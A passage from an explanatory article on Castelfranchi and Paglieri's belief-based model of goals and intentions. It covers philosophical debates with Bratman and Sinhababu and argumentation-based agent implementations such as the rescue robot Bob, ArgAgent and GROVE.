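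The best defence of the model is that she may never make the comparison. Under the definition, a goal stops being chosen only if the agent has beliefs that rank a rival above it. If she thanks the neighbour and walks to the station without comparing the lift with the train, she has no such beliefs, and the train remains her choice. Sinhababu similarly says that not reconsidering needs little explanation, since people leave most of their attitudes alone until something prompts them. But the offer of a lift is such a prompt, so something has to stop her from following it up. On Bratman's account that is a habit, which is neither a goal nor a belief. The theory could add a rule for when an agent reopens a question, but it would then need more than goals and beliefs.

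Another possibility is that an intention includes a goal about one's own goals. In 2022 Castelfranchi described the commitment in an intention as a mortgage on future decisions, and suggested that it might involve a goal of keeping the goal. The philosopher Michael Ridge had similarly proposed that intention includes a desire not to deliberate further unless new information turns up. Sinhababu objects that desires draw attention to their objects, so a person with this desire would keep watching herself for signs of deliberation, whereas most people just stop thinking about the matter. The objection also applies to Castelfranchi's suggestion, although he assigns the stronger, reflective form of such self-control to the will and not to every intention.

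*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) raises another issue through Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Unable to rank the two, he decides to stay, then changes his mind, although nothing else has changed and each choice expresses something he values. Bratman thinks this shuffling makes the young man less self-governing over time, even if he governs himself at each moment. Bratman concedes that one argument for this is inconclusive, because a plan's function might be to settle a matter only while the agent thinks the balance of reasons strongly favours the plan. He turns instead to an analogy with people acting together, in which someone who follows through on a plan is, in a sense, acting together with her earlier self.

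Sinhababu would count such wavering as evidence for his view, since desires of nearly equal strength should produce unstable intentions. He wants to explain how firm people's intentions are, while much of Bratman's argument concerns how firm they should be. A theory of what intentions consist of could leave the second question to a theory of rationality, but it would still have to explain why people often keep to a plan when something slightly better comes along. The 2006 definitions do not explain this.

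In the 1992 article, Bratman thought that designers of artificial agents had an easier task. They could build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine persist when changing course would plainly be better. A reflective person following such a policy would see, in those cases, both the reasons for having it and the overwhelming reasons to break it.

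### Plans writ large and intentions writ small

Bratman called intentions the building blocks of plans, and wrote that "plans are intentions writ large". Paglieri and Castelfranchi reversed this and called intentions "plans writ small". They argued that people sometimes plan before they have decided anything, so the building blocks of plans must be goals. Every intention also pairs a result with an action, so it contains a plan of the smallest possible size.

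The two views are closer than this reversal suggests. According to Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a later book by Bratman, Bratman's own phrase seems to imply that intentions are plans writ small. The two sides differ on the order of explanation. Makowski, who works within Bratman's theory, distinguishes plans from simple intentions. Going to Japan requires a hierarchy of further intentions about dates, tickets and hotels, while an intention to have a glass of Californian cabernet may not. For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, even the glass of wine involves a small plan, because the drinker must have some idea of how to get it.

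*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges Bratman on this order. It draws on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each new situation and chooses by simulating sequences of actions. In experiments with two-stage choices, people's first choice commonly depends on how likely it is to lead to a given second stage and on the rewards available there. The abstract concludes that people select means and ends together, so an intention does not mark the end of deliberation and the start of planning. This challenge applies less to Castelfranchi and Paglieri, since their formulas do not require the agent to choose the result before the action.

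### The 2014 restatement and the lack of replies

Castelfranchi restated the theory in *Intentions in the Light of Goals* (2014), where he argued that a theory of intention has to be based on a theory of goals. He again described an intention as two layers, the intended action and the outcome that motivates it, and added that each layer can fail in its own way. If the woman misses the 8.10, the action fails. If she catches it but finds that her sister has moved to another hospital, she has done what she intended without getting the outcome that motivated it. The first failure gives her a reason to leave home earlier, and the second gives her a reason to check her information.

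Because the 2014 article does not require an intention to begin as a desire, the theory also covers a witness who takes the 8.10 to testify in court and has no wish to go. A theory built on desires would have to assume that she desires to do her duty. In 2022 Castelfranchi called an intention "a kind of goal", the final stage of successful processing, whereas the talk had stressed that a chosen goal is not by itself an intention. His two-layer description keeps the older idea, so probably only the emphasis changed.

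No philosopher of action appears to have published a reply to the theory. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, lists only three works that cite Paglieri and Castelfranchi's 2007 paper: an article on imitation and mind reading, a survey of research on belief change, and a later paper of their own. The index is incomplete and omits work by the computer scientists who took up the model. Bratman aimed his arguments about stability at Davidson and others, and Sinhababu defended a simpler reduction, so the objections and defences above come mostly from debates that Castelfranchi and Paglieri took no part in.

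## Formal versions and simulated agents based on the model

The computer scientists who took up the four-stage model wanted agents that could explain their decisions. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues imagined robots that search a disaster area, take badly injured people to hospital and send everyone else to a shelter. Afterwards someone may ask why a robot sent a certain person to the shelter, or why it carried one casualty before another. With only two stages, desire and intention, the robot can say little more than that a desire became an intention. The four-stage model lets it also say at which stage a goal stopped and which belief was responsible. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues formalised the model in 2019 and, to their knowledge, were the first to do so.

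### How arguments move a goal forward

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues built their system on argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and the attacks among them, and a program uses it to compute which arguments it can accept together. The system accepts sets that Dung called preferred extensions. The arguments in a preferred extension do not attack each other, and they counterattack every argument that attacks one of them. No larger set that includes them all meets these two conditions.

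Before activation, a goal is a template with a blank, such as "take x to hospital". The programmer supplies a rule that a robot should take x to hospital if x is severely injured. Once the robot believes that a particular person is severely injured, the belief, the rule and the completed goal form an argument for activating that goal.

Each stage has its own framework. To pass activation, deliberation or checking, a goal needs at least one acceptable argument in its favour. It passes evaluation unless there is an acceptable argument against it. Arguments about goals never attack one another. Only an argument about the facts can defeat them, by contradicting a belief they depend on.

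The programmer also writes the objections for the evaluation stage, since what counts as impossible depends on the application. The rules for the last two stages are the same for every agent:

- no incompatibility(g) → chosen(g)
- most valuable(g) → chosen(g)
- has plans for(g) and satisfied context(g) → executive(g)

Here g is a goal, and a plan's "context" is the conditions that must hold for the plan to work. The program compares the agent's plans and resources, and adds what it finds to the agent's beliefs.

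The third rule is stricter than the 2006 definition because it requires positive beliefs, as Castelfranchi did in 2022. Preference is treated more crudely, with a single number between 0 and 1 for each goal's importance, so whoever assigns the numbers has to decide how to weigh value against urgency.

### When a goal loses its support

A monitoring module moves goals backwards when new information changes which arguments are acceptable. It also enforces a time limit, which the programmer sets.

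| What happens | Goals affected | New status |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable argument for activation remains | active, pursuable, chosen, executive | cancelled |
| An objection becomes acceptable | pursuable, chosen, executive | active |
| The argument for choosing the goal fails | chosen, executive | pursuable |
| The argument from checking fails | executive | chosen |
| The goal reaches the time limit | active, pursuable, chosen | cancelled |

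An executive goal can move back to an earlier stage only if the agent has not yet carried it out. In one passage, Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues write that a goal is cancelled if it loses its argument at deliberation, but in their list of the module's tasks, such a goal becomes pursuable again. The table follows the list, which agrees with the 2006 definitions.

The module releases the resources reserved for a chosen goal when it cancels the goal or the goal drops back to an earlier stage. If it cancels the goal or the goal returns to active, the module also deletes what the program had concluded about the goal's plans and rank. A cancelled goal can become active again later, but the agent then has to work out its plans and rank again.

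### A rescue robot with two goals

In the worked example, a robot called Bob finds a man with an open fracture of the arm. Bob's rules classify a broken bone as severe, a broken arm as not severe, and an open fracture as severe. All three rules apply to this man and produce two preferred extensions, one with two arguments that the injury is severe and the other with one argument that it is not. The system counts the arguments on each side, so Bob concludes that the man is severely injured. Counting is a poor way to weigh evidence, because knowing that a bone is broken adds nothing once Bob knows that the fracture is open.

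The goal of taking the man to hospital is now active. A second goal is also active because someone in another zone has asked for help.

At the evaluation stage, Bob considers two objections to the hospital trip. Bob cannot carry anyone who weighs more than 80 kilograms, but the man weighs 70. The trip would also be impossible without a free bed, and Bob believes that there is none until it learns of an extra bed, which defeats this objection. There is no objection to answering the call for help, so both goals become pursuable.

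Bob has 85 units of energy. The hospital trip needs 65 and answering the call for help needs 30, so Bob could do either but is 10 units short of doing both. The trip has an importance of 0.9 and the call 0.7, so Bob chooses the trip. The trip has a plan whose conditions hold, so that goal becomes executive and Bob carries it out. The goal of answering the call stays pursuable. By these figures, Bob will have 20 units left after the trip, too few to answer the call. Unless Bob recharges before the time limit, the module will cancel that goal.

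### Explaining the decision from a record

The stored reasons form one record for each goal. In words, Bob's two records contain the following:

| Status | Hospital trip | Call for help |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The man has a broken bone and an open fracture, so he is severely injured | Someone in the other zone asked for help |
| Pursuable | The extra bed defeats the objection that no bed is free | No objection arose |
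| Chosen | It is the most valuable of the conflicting goals | Not reached |
| Executive | Bob has a plan, and its conditions hold | Not reached |

The first record accounts for every step towards the hospital, but the second shows only how far the other goal progressed. The reason that goal stopped is in the first record, which shows that it conflicted with the hospital trip and that the trip was chosen because it was more valuable. Neither record includes energy, so the cause of the conflict is missing.

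In *Argumentation-based Agents that Explain their Decisions*, Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020) extended the record to include entries for statuses that a goal failed to reach, and to store the relevant arguments with the attacks among them. The agent can use this record to give a partial explanation, which contains only the arguments it accepted, or a complete one, which also includes the arguments it rejected and shows what defeated them.

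If someone asks Bob why it took the man to hospital instead of the shelter, the partial explanation is that the man had an open fracture of the arm and was therefore severely injured. The complete explanation adds that a broken arm alone might not have been severe, which would have been a reason to choose the shelter, but that an open fracture is always severe. In this version, the rule about open fractures allows no exceptions, which is a better reason than a count of arguments. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues acknowledge that the partial explanation does not make it fully clear why Bob rejected the shelter.

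A complete explanation by definition covers every stage, but the sample answers cover only activation and leave out the dispute about the bed. The researchers also worded the answers themselves and did not test whether anyone found them helpful. The record for the call for help still has a gap because its new entry for "not chosen" contains no arguments.

Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski (2020), in *An Argumentation-based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents*, filled this gap by recording which kind of incompatibility exists between two goals. They built on Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues (2020), in *An Argumentation-based Approach for Identifying and Dealing with Incompatibilities among Procedural Goals*, who detect all three kinds by comparing plans. Their example is a cleaning robot with 90 units of battery that notices some dirt and a defect in itself.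 Picking up the dirt would use 70 units, and mopping it would use 60. Going to the workshop would use 30 and put the robot out of operation, so it couldn't clean. A mechanic could instead come to the robot, which would use no battery.

Two goals conflict only if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other. A robot's goals of cleaning and getting fixed are therefore compatible if a mechanic visits, although cleaning still conflicts with going to the workshop. The robot can then explain why it did not go to the workshop and name the kind of conflict.

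This version adds up the values of the goals in each compatible set and chooses the set with the highest total. Two compatible goals worth 0.6 and 0.5 would therefore be chosen over a goal worth 0.9 that conflicts with both, whereas the 2006 definition would choose the goal worth 0.9.

### What the formal version leaves out

In the 2020 paper on explanations, an executive goal is the same thing as an intention. If Bob had chosen the hospital trip but had to wait for a road to reopen, Bob could have a future-directed intention under Paglieri and Castelfranchi's definitions but not under the formal version. *Implementando Agentes Baseados no Modelo de Processamento de Objetivos Baseado em Crenças*, a paper in Portuguese by Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla on implementing the model, stays closer to the original and matches intention to the chosen and executive stages together.

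The formal version also loses the theory's pairing of a result with an action. The goal "Take the man to hospital" names an action, but the result Bob wants, that the man gets treatment, appears nowhere. If Bob delivered the man to a hospital with no doctor on duty, the goal would be met and Bob's record would contain no sign of failure. The system does store plans and the belief that a plan exists, so a designer could rebuild the pair. As it stands, the formal work develops the account of the stages but adds almost nothing to the argument against Bratman.

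### Letting a goal decide what to believe

In the 2019 paper, the news of an extra bed attacks the objection, and nothing attacks the news. In the 2020 paper, the belief that no bed is free also counts as an argument, so it and the news attack each other. This gives two preferred extensions, one in which a bed is free and one in which the objection stands. Bob picks the first because the second would stop a goal, so the goal determines what he believes. This reverses the theory, in which beliefs determine which goals go forward.

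Boella and colleagues, who defended the politician's use of his goals to choose between beliefs, offer a way to judge this. They compare what the agent would achieve with each belief, depending on which one is true. With the 2019 energy figures, if Bob believes that a bed is free, it will either get the man into a bed or waste the trip and leave the call unanswered. If it believes that no bed is free, it will answer the call either way. One of their criteria, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the belief with the better worst case, so Bob should believe that no bed is free. Another, which they call wishful thinking, selects the belief with the best possible outcome, so Bob should believe that a bed is free.

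The politician's situation is different because he loses little by trying. But his case still shows how hard it is to tell sensible hope from wishful thinking. When Boella and colleagues formalize the case, the wishful-thinking criterion selects the beliefs they had defended as rational, while Wald's criterion, as they apply it, selects the others.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi did not rule out the influence of goals on beliefs either. Boella and colleagues note that Paglieri and Castelfranchi's separate model of belief revision selects information partly by its "likeability", meaning how well it fits the agent's goals.

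### ArgAgent and GROVE

*ArgAgent*, by Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, presents a simulator that runs the formal model. The user enters the agent's initial beliefs, rules, plans and goal ranking, and can schedule new information for later cycles. The program shows which beliefs supported each change in a goal's status and draws the arguments as a diagram. It reproduces Bob's decision to take the man to hospital. In its version of the example, the rule that a new supply of beds makes a bed available has no exceptions, which gives Bob an evidence-based reason to believe the news. The simulator also has a "completed" status for goals that succeed, which fall back to active under the 2006 definitions.

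When Jasinski and colleagues presented ArgAgent, they had not yet implemented cancellation or the return to an earlier status, so they could not use it to test the rules for losing support. Their Portuguese paper also describes changing deliberation so that a pursuable goal becomes chosen only if it is compatible with the goals already chosen or executive. This gives existing choices the advantage over new goals that Bratman wanted and the 2006 definitions lacked. But a robot already committed to a minor call might therefore not switch to a dying casualty.

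The simulator shows that a computer can carry out the forward steps of the model once someone has filled in the missing details. It is not evidence that people, or agents built differently, form intentions this way. Bob takes the man to hospital because its programmers gave it rules and numbers that produce that choice. Jasinski and colleagues found few practical uses of the model. One was a 2008 system by Sansores and Pavón, in which agents used the model to select their roles.

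In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, Leask, Alechina and Logan drop the four statuses. Their model, GROVE, combines steps from the plans for different goals into whole sequences of actions, provided that no step destroys a condition that a later one needs. From the most preferred sequences, the agent keeps those it believes it can carry out, and it performs the first action of one of them. It then updates its beliefs and goals and repeats the process. Leask and colleagues see a parallel with Castelfranchi and Paglieri, because beliefs filter the possible futures and the remaining futures determine how far the agent intends each goal.

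If Bob worked this way, it would start on the preferred trip, because no sequence that included both trips would fit within its 85 units. It would keep the call for help on its list indefinitely, since a GROVE agent keeps its main goals even when it cannot currently achieve them. If it found a charging point, a sequence with both trips might become possible.

GROVE also gives the agent a little of the stability that the 2006 definitions do not explain. After each change, the agent tries to preserve as many of its completed steps as it can, so if two courses are equally good, it continues with the one it has started. It still switches to a slightly better course, so the woman on her way to the train would accept the neighbour's lift. Because only completed steps count, a decision she made the evening before would not bind her.

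Leask and colleagues proved that a GROVE agent's beliefs and goals are consistent, that it can carry out what it intends, and that it never intends something it believes it has already achieved. The proofs assume that actions always have their expected effects. The designer must also supply the preferences among sequences, which are much of what the account of deliberation was supposed to explain.

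### Agents without a list of beliefs

All these systems store each goal and belief as a separate item, so a program can look up which belief stopped which goal. An agent that learns from experience may have no such list. In the model-based reinforcement learning discussed in the 2026 conference abstract on planning, learned probabilities function much like means-end beliefs, and expected rewards function much like value beliefs. If a probability falls, the agent may choose differently, just as Bob would if it lost a belief. But there is no sharp boundary between one goal status and the next unless a designer adds thresholds.

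A language model can write out its goals and reasons, and a designer could have it keep a record like Bob's. Bob's record explains Bob's choice because the program computed the choice from the arguments recorded there, whereas a language model's written reasons may have played no part in its choice. One test would be to remove the entry about the free bed and see whether the model still sets off for the hospital. If it does, that entry was not a supporting belief in Castelfranchi and Paglieri's sense.
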